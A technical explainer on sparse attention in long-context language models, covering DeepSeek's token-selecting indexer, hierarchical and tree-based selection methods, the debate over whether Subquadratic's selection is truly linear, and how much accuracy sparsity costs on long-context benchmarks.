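DeepSeek's next design selects individual tokens. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) introduces DeepSeek Sparse Attention (DSA), which GLM-5, from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, has since adopted.

In each layer, the indexer computes 64 short queries for the new token, a weight for each of these queries, and one short key, which it stores for later use. It then scores every earlier token s for the new token t:

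I(t, s) = Σⱼ wⱼ · ReLU(qⱼ · kₛ)

Here qⱼ and wⱼ are the query and weight of indexer head j, and kₛ is the indexer key of token s. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. DeepSeek chose it for speed, since it requires far less computation than the exponentials in softmax. The model keeps the 2,048 tokens with the highest scores, and all the main heads compute ordinary softmax attention over only those tokens.

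Suppose a text lists locker numbers as "Ana 5 Tom 3", and the model now has to write Ana's number. A toy indexer has two heads and keeps two tokens. The first entry of each invented key is positive for Ana and negative for Tom, and the second marks a number. Head 1 searches for Ana with the query (2, 0) and has weight 1. Head 2 searches for numbers with the query (0, 3) and has weight 0.5.

| Token | Indexer key | Head 1 after ReLU | Head 2 after ReLU | Score |
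|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | (1, 0) | 2 | 0 | 2.0 |
| 5 | (1, 1) | 2 | 3 | 3.5 |
| Tom | (−1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0.0 |
| 3 | (−1, 1) | 0 | 3 | 1.5 |

The model keeps "5" and "Ana", then compares its full query with their full keys. If the resulting scores are 3 and 1, "5" gets 88 percent of the weight. The output doesn't include the indexer's scores. ReLU lets a token qualify by matching in a single head. Without it, the token "3" would have scored −0.5, because its mismatch in head 1 would have outweighed its match in head 2.

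Selecting tokens uses the reading budget more precisely than selecting blocks. If a query needs 2,048 tokens that all lie in different blocks, DSA can read all of them, while a MiniMax head can read only 16. But DSA has to collect its tokens from scattered places in memory, and all its heads share one selection, whereas each group of heads in MiniMax's design makes its own.

### How developers train the indexer

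DeepSeek trains the indexer to imitate the main attention because the indexer would learn nothing from the ordinary training objective. Training adjusts a model according to how small changes affect its prediction, but a small change in one of the indexer's scores usually leaves the list of 2,048 tokens, and therefore the prediction, unchanged.

In the first stage, the model still uses dense attention, and DeepSeek trains only the indexer, freezing everything else. For each query, it adds up the attention weights of all the main heads and rescales them to a total of one. It then converts the indexer's scores into weights with softmax and adjusts the indexer to reduce the KL divergence, a measure of how much the two sets of weights differ. In the locker example, softmax turns the indexer's scores into weights of 0.16, 0.72, 0.02 and 0.10. If the main heads' combined weights are 0.30, 0.60,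 0.05 and 0.05, training will raise the score of "Ana" and lower those of "5" and "3". This stage took 1,000 steps and 2.1 billion tokens.

In the second stage, DeepSeek switched on the selection and trained the whole model for another 943.7 billion tokens. The main model learned only from next-token prediction, and the indexer only from the KL divergence. This comparison now covered only the 2,048 selected tokens, so the indexer's objective did not directly penalize it for overlooking a useful token.

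The training target has two other weaknesses. It combines all 128 heads of DeepSeek-V3.2, so a token that gets all of one head's weight and none from the others makes up only 0.8 percent of the target. That is still well above the average share of a selected token, so the indexer can learn to find it. The target also leaves out the value vectors, so in the example from Wan and colleagues, where a key with 1 percent of the weight supplied nearly all of the output, even a perfectly trained indexer would rank that key last.

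Yuan and colleagues had tried a similar separate objective for selecting blocks in a 3-billion-parameter model and got a worse training loss than with NSA. Yet DSA and MiniMax's indexer both learn from a separate objective. In both designs, that objective can't alter the rest of the model, which may be why it no longer does harm. DeepSeek has since dropped the dense stage as well, training *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) with sparse attention from the beginning.

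### Is the saving only a constant factor?

DSA's main attention takes compute that grows linearly with the length of the text, since each query reads at most 2,048 tokens. But the indexer still scores every pair of tokens, so its compute grows with the square of the length, as DeepSeek acknowledges.

*Debunking claims about subquadratic attention* estimates that the indexer does about one eighth of the work of the dense attention it replaces. Its number of heads times the length of their vectors is half that of dense attention, which halves the arithmetic. It computes scores but doesn't average any values, which halves the arithmetic again. It also replaces 16-bit numbers with 8-bit ones, which chips can process about twice as fast.

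The table applies this estimate to whole texts. It gives the average work per token, measured in dense comparisons, so each indexer score counts as one eighth of a comparison.

| Context length | Dense attention | Indexer | Attention to selected tokens | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 5,000 | 625 | 1,838 | 2.0 times |
| 100,000 | 50,000 | 6,250 | 2,027 | 6.0 times |
| 1 million | 500,000 | 62,500 | 2,046 | 7.7 times |
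| 10 million | 5,000,000 | 625,000 | 2,048 | 8.0 times |

The saving levels off at a factor of eight, so the same compute covers a text only about 2.8 times as long (the square root of eight). In texts shorter than 2,048 tokens, the model selects every token, so the indexer adds computation without saving any. The post concludes that DSA belongs with constant-factor improvements such as FlashAttention and grouped-query attention.

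Measurements support the argument about growth, though the factor isn't always eight. Based on the post's reading of the slopes in DeepSeek's chart of serving costs, each additional token of context raised the cost of prefill about an eighth as much as with dense attention, and the cost of decode only about a twentieth as much.

Differences in vector size probably explain most of the gap. In prefill, each of the 128 main heads uses keys with 192 entries and values with 128, which takes 128 × (192 + 128), or 40,960, multiplications per pair of tokens. The indexer takes 64 × 128, or 8,192, which is a fifth as many, or effectively a tenth after counting its faster 8-bit arithmetic. In decode, DeepSeek's program works directly on the compressed vectors in the cache, which are much longer. Dense attention then takes 139,264 multiplications per pair, so the same calculation gives a factor of 34.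 The measured factors of 8 and 20 are lower than these estimates of 10 and 34, as expected in a real system with overhead, but they are also larger in decode than in prefill.

Zan and colleagues timed the two parts of a DSA layer separately. These are the times for one decode step with four users on Meituan's hardware:

| Context length | Indexer (ms) | Attention to selected tokens (ms) | Indexer's share |
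|---|---|---|---|
| 4K | 0.034 | 0.097 | 26% |
| 64K | 0.078 | 0.097 | 45% |
| 128K | 0.154 | 0.100 | 61% |
| 256K | 0.302 | 0.102 | 75% |
| 1,024K | 0.930 | 0.102 | 90% |

The attention takes about a tenth of a millisecond at every context length. The indexer, which selects the tokens to read, takes longer than the attention beyond about 100,000 tokens. At a million tokens, it takes 90 percent of the layer's time and the attention takes the other 10 percent. When the context grows eightfold, from 128K to 1,024K tokens, the indexer's time grows sixfold. Its time per token therefore grows almost linearly with context length, and its total time over a whole text grows almost quadratically.

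Removing the indexer doesn't necessarily change this. In *Scaling Parameter and Context in Attention*, Fu, Wang and Li (2026) send each token to only a few of a layer's heads, and each head stores and reads only the tokens it received. Choosing a token's heads takes the same work at any text length. With eight of 32 heads active and the tokens evenly spread, each head holds a quarter of the n tokens, so the eight active heads together read 2n entries, against 32n for dense attention with 32 heads. That is a sixteenth as many, but the number still doubles when the text doubles in length. Fu and colleagues have tested the idea only in models with up to 1.2 billion parameters.

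The post is right that DSA is still quadratic, but such improvements can still be large because developers can combine several constant factors. DeepSeek's later models both shorten the list that the indexer scans and run the indexer in fewer layers.

### DeepSeek-V4 shortens the list

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes two kinds of attention layer, which mostly alternate. Both merge neighboring tokens into a single cache entry.

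Compressed sparse attention makes one entry for every four tokens. Each entry is a weighted sum over eight tokens, those four and the four before them, with separate weights for each dimension. The model compresses the indexer's keys in the same way, so at a million tokens the indexer scans 250,000 entries. The indexer still has 64 heads of 128 dimensions each, but now uses 4-bit numbers. A query reads the best 512 entries in the smaller model, V4-Flash, and the best 1,024 in V4-Pro. Since each entry stands for four tokens, V4-Flash's selection covers about as many tokens as DSA's, and V4-Pro's covers about twice as many.

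Heavily compressed attention makes one entry for every 128 tokens and has no indexer. The developers of the serving software vLLM point out that a million tokens become about 8,000 entries, few enough for every query to attend to all of them. These layers give the model an overview, but a single vector can hardly preserve every name and number in 128 tokens, so exact details probably have to come through the other layers.

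Both kinds of layer also read the last 128 tokens uncompressed, because the mask blocks any compressed entry that includes later tokens. Token 100, for instance, lies inside the first group of 128, so it has no finished entry to read in a heavily compressed layer. V4 also has a built-in attention sink, an extra number that each head learns and adds to the softmax denominator, so the weights of the real tokens can add up to less than one.

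Compression reduces the quadratic work in both kinds of layer but doesn't eliminate it. For each new token, the indexer scans n/4 entries and the heavily compressed layers attend to n/128. The main attention has more heads and longer vectors than the indexer, so each entry takes more computation. In V4-Pro, attending to all the 128-token entries takes half as many multiplications as the indexer's scan of the four-token entries, and it doesn't benefit from 4-bit arithmetic as the indexer does.

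### Sharing one selection among several layers

Neighboring layers often attend most to the same tokens, so one layer can run the indexer and pass its list of tokens to the next few. Zan and colleagues found that simply copying the list made their models substantially worse. When they trained each indexer to match the attention of all the layers it serves, two layers could share a list without losing quality.

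*Multi-layer Indexer* (2026) tests much more sharing in DeepSeek-V3.2. With the indexer in an eighth of the layers, scores on three long-text tests fell by 0.1 to 0.7 points, which is within the margin of error. With the indexer in one layer out of 32, the score on LongBench v2, a set of difficult questions about long documents, fell by 29.8 points. Distillation, in which the indexer learns from the original model's attention, reduced that drop to 5.2 points. The right amount of sharing therefore seems to vary a lot between models and training methods.

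Zan and colleagues also reduce the scan within a layer. Their indexer first scores whole pages of tokens, then scores individual tokens only in the highest-scoring pages. This works without further training, but the number of pages to score still grows with the length of the text. To reduce scattered reads, they reserve part of the reading budget for the first tokens and a window of recent ones, which lie next to each other in memory.

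### V4.1-Flash scans the full context in four layers

DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash combines compression with sharing. It has 40 layers, and DeepSeek calls the first 20 the encoder and the last 20 the decoder. The decoder layers compute their long-range keys and values from the encoder's final output, so most prompt tokens don't need to pass through the decoder. This nearly halves the computation needed for prefill.

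The first two layers use only a sliding window, and the other 38 work in one of three modes. Four layers, in Full mode, compute their own long-range keys and values and run the indexer over the whole context. Another four, in Reindex mode, use an earlier layer's keys and values but select tokens with their own indexer queries. The remaining 30, in Reuse mode, also reuse an earlier layer's selection. Every layer still computes its own window of 128 recent tokens and its own attention queries, so two layers can extract different information from the same entries.

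Three of the Full layers are in the encoder, where each cache entry covers two tokens. The fourth is the first layer of the decoder, which has one entry per token. This layer scores all n positions and selects the best 512 for its own attention. It also prepares a smaller pool for the Reindex layers, in what DeepSeek calls a hierarchical indexer:

1. It divides the positions into blocks of eight and gives each block the score of its best position.
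2. It puts the 2,048 best blocks into the pool, which makes 16,384 positions.
3. Each Reindex layer scores only the positions in the pool and selects its own 512.

At a million tokens, the pool contains 1.6 percent of the positions. The Reindex layers can select only from this pool, so their long-range attention can't reach a useful token if it scored poorly in the first decoder layer. The pool is 32 times as large as each final selection to make this less likely. DeepSeek also applies this restriction during the last phase of training, so the later layers learn to work with the pool.

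The next table shows how many scores the indexers compute for one new token after a million tokens of context. DeepSeek-V3.2 accepts only about 128,000 tokens, so its column is hypothetical.

| | V3.2 | V4-Pro | V4.1-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layers | 61 | 61 | 40 |
| Layers with an indexer that scans the full context | 61 | 30 | 4 |
| Entries scored, all layers together | 61 million | 7.5 million | 2.6 million |
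| Heads per indexer | 64 | 64 | 32 |
| Long-range entries each query reads in a sparse layer | 2,048 | 1,024 | 512 |

The three encoder scans cover 500,000 entries each, and the first decoder layer covers a million. The four Reindex layers together add 65,536. Without the pool, they would add four million, for a total of 6.5 million. V4.1-Flash also has half as many indexer heads as V3.2, so its indexers need about 1/48 as many multiplications as V3.2's would.

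Doubling the context still doubles the work of the four full scans and the size of the cache. In prefill, the three encoder scans run for nearly every prompt token, so the total work for a prompt still has a quadratic term. Only the work of the Reindex layers and of attention to the selected entries has a fixed limit per token.

The indexer's full scans now add little arithmetic at the context lengths DeepSeek offers. According to *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*, generating a token takes a quarter more arithmetic at a million tokens of context than at 4,000, and nearly all of the increase comes from these scans. If they kept growing at the same rate up to ten million tokens, they would add about two and a half times the arithmetic of the rest of the model, and the indexer would again be the largest part of the work.

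## Can the selection step itself be made sub-quadratic?

In a long enough text, sparse attention spends most of its time in the indexer, which selects what to attend to. Lufkin and colleagues put the indexer's share of the time in sparse layers at 60 to 90 percent near a million tokens. In *Latent Sparse Attention*, Kubicek, Caciolai and colleagues (2026) timed one layer of Zhipu AI's sparse model GLM-5.3-Flash at ten million tokens, where the indexer took 98 percent of the prefill time. If the indexer took no time, that layer would run 58 times as fast in prefill and 8.9 times as fast in decode.

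Shortening the indexer's list or running the indexer in fewer layers reduces this work by a constant factor. Slowing the work's growth requires scoring only a small part of the text for each query, and most methods that try this arrange the keys in a tree.

### Searching a tree of summaries

Suppose a program takes a text of a million tokens and summarizes every ten neighboring keys in one vector. It then summarizes those 100,000 vectors ten at a time, and does the same to the resulting 10,000, which leaves 1,000 summaries that cover 1,000 tokens each. Building this tree of summaries takes little computation, because each level has a tenth as many entries as the one below.

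A query starts at the top, keeps the 200 best summaries, scores only the entries underneath them, and repeats this until it reaches the keys:

| Level | Entries in the text | Entries the query scores | Entries it keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries of 1,000 tokens | 1,000 | 1,000 | 200 |
| Summaries of 100 tokens | 10,000 | 2,000 | 200 |
| Summaries of 10 tokens | 100,000 | 2,000 | 200 |
| Keys | 1,000,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |

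The query makes 7,000 comparisons in total. Dense attention needs a million, and a flat scan of all the ten-token summaries needs 102,000, including the keys it selects. If the text grows to ten million tokens, the tree gets one more level and the query makes 9,000 comparisons, while dense attention and the flat scan each need about ten times as many as before. Work per token therefore grows with log n, and work over the whole text grows with n log n.

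This only holds if the tree gets deeper as the text gets longer. If the number of levels were fixed at three, a billion-token text would have a million summaries at the top, and every query would have to score all of them. DeepSeek's hierarchical indexer similarly stays quadratic because its first scan covers every position.

The number of branches each query opens also has to grow more slowly than n. If that number is fixed, total computation grows as n log n. If it grows as n^0.7, total computation grows as n^1.7, which is still sub-quadratic but far from linear. And if a query spreads its attention evenly over the text, the search has to open nearly every branch to capture most of the weight.

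The main risk is discarding the right branch near the top of the tree. Suppose Ana's locker number appears once, in the middle of 1,000 tokens about the weather. If the top summary reflects only the weather, the search discards all 1,000 tokens at the first step and cannot recover them. If each step keeps the right branch 95 percent of the time, the locker number survives three steps 86 percent of the time and six steps 74 percent of the time. A flat indexer can make this mistake only once. If the conjecture behind the lower bounds on attention holds, no tree can be both fast and reliable on every text, so a tree has to exploit some regularity in real text.

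### How Zyphra Hierarchical Attention summarizes keys

Zyphra Hierarchical Attention, the method of Lufkin and colleagues, tries to make wrong turns rare by improving the summaries. A good summary should predict how much weight a query would give to all the keys in a chunk together. Before softmax rescales it, the logarithm of that weight is

F(q) = log Σⱼ exp(q · kⱼ / √dₕ)

where the sum runs over the keys in the chunk. Take a chunk of four keys that a query would score 10, 0, 0 and 0. The correct value of F is 10.0. The average of the four keys scores only 2.5, and adding log 4 for the size of the chunk gives 3.9. That makes the chunk's estimated weight about 450 times too small.

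Zyphra's method instead uses reference queries, vectors trained to resemble the queries the model tends to produce. It runs ordinary attention from a reference query over the chunk and stores the weighted average of the keys as the summary. If the reference query scores the keys 5, 0, 0 and 0, the first key gets 98 percent of the weight, and the real query scores 9.8 against this summary. The method also stores a small correction, here 0.12, which brings the estimate to 9.9.

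The same summary works badly for a query that matches the second key. For that query, the summary would score about 0.2, although the correct value of F is again 10.0. The tree therefore stores a summary for each of several reference queries, up to 16 in the tests, and uses whichever scores highest. Each summary is a tangent to the curve F. Because F is convex, its tangents never rise above it, so the estimate is never too high, but it can be low enough to hide an important key. The program builds the higher levels the same way, from the summaries below them.

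The method chooses branches by top-p selection. At each level, it converts the estimates into shares and opens the fewest nodes whose shares add up to at least p. It always reads the unfinished chunk at the end and the first token, which often serves as an attention sink.

How much the program reads therefore depends on the task. With p at 0.9, three levels and about 64,000 tokens of context, it kept 0.44 percent of the chunks on RULER, whose filler text is mostly irrelevant. It kept 5.0 percent on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software bugs to fix, and 7.4 percent on novels. A fixed budget would be too large for RULER or too small for the novels.

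Converting an existing model takes little training. Lufkin and colleagues froze Alibaba's Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and trained only the reference queries, which have 81,920 parameters in a model of 35 billion. They trained these to make the estimated shares match the dense model's attention at every level of the tree. Training used a billion tokens, in texts of 32,000 tokens.

### How accurate the Zyphra trees are

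Lufkin and colleagues tested a deep tree, with six levels and four children per node, and a wide one with a single level of 256-token chunks. Both used 16 reference queries and scored within the noise of the dense model on reasoning, coding and most long-context tests. The exception was RULER, where the deep tree read between 1 and 6 percent of the keys and scored 93.3 percent, compared with 96.0 percent for dense attention.

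Lufkin and colleagues also fitted MiniMax's block indexer to the same model. On the long-document test LongBench v2, it scored 12.7 points below the deep tree while reading about as many keys, even though it had 40 times as much training data. But MiniMax normally goes on to train the whole model with sparse attention. They skipped that step for both methods, so the comparison probably understates what MiniMax's indexer can do.

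Depth itself did little harm. Among trees whose top nodes all covered 4,096 tokens, the deeper ones were more accurate when they read the same number of keys. The choice of p, the share of estimated weight to keep at each level, mattered much more because its effect compounds. If each of six levels keeps 95 percent, about 74 percent is left at the bottom. With p at 0.7, only 12 percent is left, and the deep tree's score on the AIME mathematics exam fell to 44.0 percent, compared with 93.1 percent for dense attention. Direct measurements were consistent with this calculation. Three levels at 0.9 should keep at least 73 percent of the weight, and the selected chunks typically held 78 to 80 percent.

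This makes it hard to keep deepening the tree. With p fixed at 0.75, five levels retain 24 percent of the weight, and the share approaches zero as the tree gets deeper. Retaining 75 percent overall requires a p of 0.944 at each of five levels, or 0.986 at each of twenty. As p approaches one, the query opens nearly every branch and the cost becomes quadratic again. To keep both the speed and the accuracy, the share of weight that matters has to shrink as texts grow, and p has to change with it at the right rate. Lufkin and colleagues saw a suitable pattern in novels of up to 256,000 tokens, the longest length at which they tested accuracy, and acknowledge that it might not hold in longer texts.

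The method also does worse on some models. Nemotron-3.5-Lightning, which lacks positional encoding, kept its coding scores but lost more on retrieval. Models with fewer than a billion parameters often performed poorly after conversion. Lufkin and colleagues attribute this to the small models' noisier attention.

### Zyphra's speedups come from a model of the hardware

Zyphra hasn't released optimized GPU programs for the method. Lufkin and colleagues instead calculated how long each step should take from its arithmetic, its memory traffic and the number of processors it can occupy. The last factor matters for trees because their levels run one after another, and a level with few candidates leaves much of the chip idle.

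Their calculation covers the decode time of one attention layer serving one user. By their estimate, the tree becomes faster than dense attention at about 48,000 tokens and faster than MiniMax Sparse Attention at about 480,000. At a billion tokens, it would be roughly 400 times as fast as dense attention and 55 times as fast as MiniMax's method. No existing model can work with a text that long, so the speed and accuracy at that length are both extrapolations.

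The speed and accuracy figures also come from different trees. The tree in the speed calculation has eight children per node, one reference query and a p of 0.75. Lufkin and colleagues report that it performs well with two levels, but at a billion tokens it would need five. The deep tree that scored 93.3 percent used a p of 0.95 and stored 16 summaries for every four tokens. Over all its levels, that makes about 5.3 summary vectors per token, compared with two vectors per token in the KV cache, so at the same precision its index would take more than two and a half times as much memory as the cache. The index for the tree in the speed calculation would take about 7 percent as much memory as the cache.

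### HiP and PISA

Other groups had already reached n log n with simpler trees. HiP, which Heejun Lee and colleagues introduced in 2025, requires no training. It divides the text into regions, keeps a fixed number of the best ones, and splits those into smaller regions, repeating until it reaches small blocks.

Tang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Block Sparse Attention with Log-Linear Complexity*, train models from scratch with a similar tree, which they call PISA. Its lowest level consists of blocks of 64 tokens, and each node above has two children. The summaries are plain averages, but PISA scores each node by combining the exponentials of its children's scores, so one high-scoring child can give the node a high score.

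A single-needle test with 16,000 tokens of context shows how much this scoring helps. The table gives the accuracy of four models with 2.67 billion parameters:

| Method | Needles found |
|---|---|
| Dense attention | 98.8% |
| PISA | 71.3% |
| PISA's tree, scoring nodes by their averages | 60.3% |
| Flat scan of block averages | 59.7% |

With plain averages, the tree was as accurate as the flat scan. The better scoring added 11 points. DeepSeek's Native Sparse Attention, which scans every block but learns its summaries, found 91.7 percent. At this length, the quality of the summaries mattered far more than whether the program searched them with a tree.

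PISA's tree-based selection was slower than a flat scan up to 16,000 tokens, but 2.9 times as fast at 64,000 and almost ten times as fast at 256,000. Tang and colleagues tested accuracy only up to 16,000 tokens, where the tree doesn't save any time. Kubicek and colleagues tried a tree of this general type at greater lengths, without training it. At a million tokens, it scored about 63 on RULER with both models they tested, while their own tree scored 78 with one and 88 with the other.

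### Latent Sparse Attention groups keys by content

That other tree comes from Latent Sparse Attention, which Kubicek and colleagues developed at Prefrontal AI, a London company. Neighboring tokens are often only loosely related, so a summary of ten consecutive tokens often mixes unrelated information. Latent Sparse Attention instead groups keys by similarity, as the Reformer did, but in a space learned for that purpose.

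The version for existing models works like this:

1. A small trained matrix shortens each key to 64 numbers. The program scales the result to length one and adds up every four neighbors.
2. Within each stretch of 512 tokens, it repeatedly merges the most similar groups until 64 buckets remain, with about eight tokens in each. It stores the average direction of each bucket and the positions of its tokens. Finished buckets never change, so new text doesn't force the program to sort the old text again.
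3. A new query, shortened by a second matrix, scores the buckets. The program opens the best ones until it has up to 4,096 tokens.
4. The model runs ordinary attention over those tokens, the first four and the last 512.

Kubicek and colleagues trained only these matrices and one scaling factor per layer, on 352 million tokens. Their search has a flat version, which scores every bucket, and a tree version, which groups the buckets into larger clusters and keeps the best 2,048 at each level.

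With the flat search, one attention layer of GLM-5.3-Flash ran 22.7 times as fast in prefill and 4.6 times as fast in decode as with the model's own sparse attention, at ten million tokens on an Nvidia H200 chip. In Qwen3.8-27B, whose original attention layers are dense, the speedups were 72.4 times in prefill and 42.5 times in decode. Unlike Zyphra's figures, these are measurements of working programs. But the flat search is still quadratic. It scans half as many entries as GLM's own indexer, each half as long, and uses a single index query for all the heads.

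The tree is not yet faster than this flat scan in prefill. At ten million tokens, a query scores about 1.25 million buckets in the flat version and, by a count from the published settings, some 40,000 to 50,000 in the tree version. Yet the whole model took slightly longer to produce its first token with the tree. A GPU scans one long list efficiently, whereas a tree sends each query to different places in memory, one level after another. Kubicek and colleagues expect the tree to be faster in prefill only beyond ten million tokens. In decode with one user, it is faster from about five million.

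These are the first-token times for GLM-5.3-Flash on eight H200 chips. The exponent is the power of n that would produce the growth between the two lengths.

| Attention method | 1 million tokens | 10 million tokens | Exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own sparse attention | 18.1 s | 452 s | 1.40 |
| Latent Sparse Attention, flat | 16.6 s | 202 s | 1.08 |
| Latent Sparse Attention, tree | 18.5 s | 211 s | 1.06 |

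The flat method is quadratic, but its total time grows almost linearly over this range because the quadratic part is still small compared with the rest of the model's computation.

The tree was also less accurate on this model. At ten million tokens it scored 55.8 on RULER, against 66.8 for the flat search, which was within four points of the original sparse attention. On Qwen3.8-27B, the tree stayed close to the flat version, which beat dense attention at ten million tokens, 63.9 to 59.9. That length is far beyond what Qwen advertises for the model, so reading fewer tokens may simply have reduced noise. The researchers didn't train the whole models to work with the selection, and doing so might improve the tree's accuracy.

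They did train small models with the method from the start. These had half a billion parameters, with attention in every fourth layer and linear attention in the others. They cluster their ordinary attention keys and learn only from predicting the next token, with no separate training for the indexer. At 128,000 tokens, the method's loss on new text was 1.085, the same as with dense attention, compared with 1.100 for PISA and 1.117 for Native Sparse Attention. At the same length, the method scored 32.2 on RULER, against 34.7 for dense attention and less than 20 for the other two. Each attention layer trained 1.6 times as fast as a dense one. All of this used the flat search, so nobody knows yet whether a model can learn equally well with the tree.

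### The dispute over Subquadratic

Subquadratic, a startup in Miami, says it has solved the problem with a selection step whose total computation grows only linearly. It launched in May 2026 with $29 million in funding and a model it said could read 12 million tokens. According to The Next Web, the claims were bold enough to draw comparisons with Theranos, the blood-testing company that collapsed in a fraud scandal, but later test results supported much of what the startup had said.

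The company has disclosed little about how its model selects tokens. In *SubQ-1.1-Small Technical Report*, Ramirez, Whedon and colleagues explain in some detail how they converted an open-weight model and trained it on long texts. They write that selection, retrieval and attention each take linear time and that the selection depends on content, but they call the selection mechanism "outside the scope of this report".

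Their figures don't show how much compute selection takes. For a layer in the style of DeepSeek-V3.2 at a million tokens, they count 568.3 trillion FLOPs for attention to the selected tokens, plus 16 times as much for DeepSeek's indexer. For a whole layer with Subquadratic's method and the same reading budget, they also give 568.3 trillion, which leaves nothing for selection. The whole-layer figure also matches the attention figure at every other length in the comparison. Either selection takes too little compute to change the first four digits, or they left it out of the count.

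Appen, a data company that Subquadratic engaged, ran the outside tests. Bruccoleri and Sinanan-Singh (2026), in *Benchmarking Subquadratic’s latest model & SSA Kernel*, report that the attention program ran 56 times as fast as FlashAttention-2 at a million tokens. Ramirez and colleagues report that one layer on an H100 took 0.97 seconds with the program and 54.2 seconds with FlashAttention-2. So the program is fast, although Kubicek and colleagues compared their training speeds with the newer FlashAttention-3, which would be a harder baseline.

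*Putting SubQ 1.1 Small Preview to the Test on Long-Context Retrieval* (Sinanan-Singh and Rabbani, 2026) then assessed the model itself. According to Subquadratic's *Introducing SubQ 1.1 Small* (2026), Appen verified the model's scores, including 99.12 percent on RULER at 128,000 tokens and 98 percent (49 of 50 texts) at 12 million tokens on finding a single planted fact, the easiest kind of retrieval. These tests address the model's speed and accuracy but can't show how its selection step scales.

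On December 2, 2026, Subquadratic released SubQ Savant, which accepts four million tokens. The company's chief executive, Alex Whedon, told Kyt Dotson of SiliconANGLE (2026) that customers should get used to a window of that size before the company expands it. The company's *Introducing SubQ Savant, an Ultra-Long Context Reasoning Model* (2026) reports a RULER score of 92.6 percent at four million tokens, and first-token times of 10.28 seconds at one million tokens and 45.00 seconds at four million.

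Savant's time grows by a factor of 4.38 when the text gets four times as long, which corresponds to n^1.07. If all the work were quadratic, the longer text would have taken 164 seconds. Dense attention throughout the model is therefore very unlikely, but the figures don't show that selection is linear. The flat version of Latent Sparse Attention had an exponent of 1.08 even though it includes a quadratic scan. Savant's two times would also fit a formula with a small quadratic term, 9.96n + 0.32n² seconds with n in millions. That term would account for only 5 of the 45 seconds for the longer text. Growth as n log n would give a factor of 4.40, almost exactly what the company measured.

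The announcement also states that Savant's compute per token is constant, but its other figures suggest a slight increase. It reports that Savant, counting selection, uses 23 times less compute than dense attention at 128,000 tokens and 575 times less at four million. Between those lengths, the text gets 31 times as long and dense attention's compute grows about 980-fold, while Savant's advantage grows 25-fold. Savant's total compute must therefore grow about 39-fold, rather than the 31-fold that constant compute per token would give. Growth as n log n would make it about 40-fold, so Savant could be using a tree or something similar, although a small quadratic term could also produce these figures.

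A timing at 12 million tokens, the length the company promised in May, would help distinguish these explanations. On similar hardware, the first token should take about 145 seconds under n log n growth and 166 under the formula with the quadratic term.

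## How much accuracy does sparse attention lose?

Sparse attention usually loses little accuracy when an answer depends on a few sentences, and more when it depends on most of the text or on several steps of reasoning. In most long-context tests, the answer depends on only a few sentences, as *Playing log(N)-Questions over Wikipedia Abstracts* (2026) points out. For example, Subquadratic's model scored 98 percent at 12 million tokens on texts with a single planted fact.

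### What the main tests ask

The table gives an invented sample task for each main type of test.

| Test | Sample task | What the answer depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Needle in a haystack | A novel contains the added sentence "Ana's locker number is 5." What is her locker number? | One sentence |
| RULER, variable tracking | The lines "X1 = 4071", "X7 = X1" and "X3 = X7" lie far apart. Which variables equal 4071? | A few lines, each of which leads to the next |
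| RULER, common words | Which ten words occur most often in this list? | The whole list |
| MRCR | In a long chat, the user asked for a poem about penguins eight times. Repeat the third poem. | Eight similar passages and their order |
| LongBench v2 | Which of four statements about this software project's error handling is correct? | Anything from one passage to many files |

RULER also includes several kinds of needle tasks and ordinary questions about documents. OpenAI's MRCR scores an answer by how closely it matches the original passage, so a partly correct answer earns partial credit. LongBench v2 has 503 multiple-choice questions with four options each, so guessing scores 25 percent.

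A method that reads 2,048 of 128,000 tokens has plenty of room for one planted sentence, and that sentence is easy to select because it and the question both mention Ana's locker. When the task is to find the most frequent words, every token in the list matters a little and none stands out, so any small selection leaves out most of the evidence. Variable tracking needs few tokens, but they are hard to recognize. The line "X3 = X7" has nothing in common with the number 4071, so it can be identified as relevant only after the model connects X7 to that number.

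### Six methods on nine tasks

*The Sparse Frontier* (Nawrot, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared six methods that work on existing models without further training. It tested them on Qwen 2.5, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 3 models with 4 to 72 billion parameters, using texts of 16,000 to 128,000 tokens. Sparsity, the share of comparisons that a method skips, went up to 0.95, which leaves one comparison in twenty.

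Three of the methods speed up prefill. In each head, Vertical-Slash lets every query read the same selected individual tokens, plus the tokens at certain fixed distances before it. FlexPrefill also selects tokens and distances, but varies how many it selects to reach a given share of the attention weight. Block-Sparse selects blocks of keys separately for each block of queries. The other three methods speed up decode. SnapKV deletes low-scoring tokens from the cache, and Ada-SnapKV does the same but varies how many tokens it keeps in each head. Quest keeps the whole cache but, for each new token, reads only the pages it predicts are most relevant.

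The nine tasks were three sets of questions about documents, three tasks from RULER and three tasks based on computer-generated stories. How much sparsity a model tolerated varied greatly between them:

| Type of task | Example | Effect of sparsity |
|---|---|---|
| One question about one document | A reading-comprehension question | Minimal loss even at 0.95 |
| Several facts at once | 16 questions about different chapters | Substantial loss at 0.8 to 0.9 |
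| Tracing or aggregation | List the chapters in which nobody buys anything | Loss from 0.5 to 0.67 with some methods |

In the worst cases, skipping only half of the comparisons was enough to lower accuracy. An average over all nine tasks would hide this loss, as would a test with only the first kind of question.

No prefill method was best at every task. Vertical-Slash did well at finding facts because it can pick single tokens. Block-Sparse did better at tracing and aggregation because different parts of the text can attend to different blocks. Quest was the best decode method overall, since it selects again for each new token and can return to anything it skipped earlier. But it did badly at retrieving random strings of symbols, because their keys are hard to tell apart once blended into a page summary.

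Even so, sparsity was often worth the lost accuracy. Nawrot and colleagues found that large sparse models had higher average scores than smaller dense ones using the same compute. For Qwen 2.5 at 128,000 tokens, all the best trade-offs between score and compute were highly sparse. In prefill, the best sparsities were between 0.8 and 0.93, and 0.95 was too high. In decode, even 0.95 was better than switching to a smaller dense model. They measured compute by counting FLOPs and memory reads, not by timing the models. They also averaged scores over the nine tasks, so someone who mainly needs aggregation might still be better off with the smaller dense model.

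Longer texts tolerated more sparsity. The first row below gives the loss as a share of the dense score, averaged over tasks, methods and models:

| | 16,000 tokens | 32,000 tokens | 64,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss when reading 1/20 of the text | 33% | 26% | 20% |
| Share needed to keep the loss near 20% | 1/10 | 1/15 | 1/20 |
| The same share in tokens | 1,600 | 2,100 | 3,200 |

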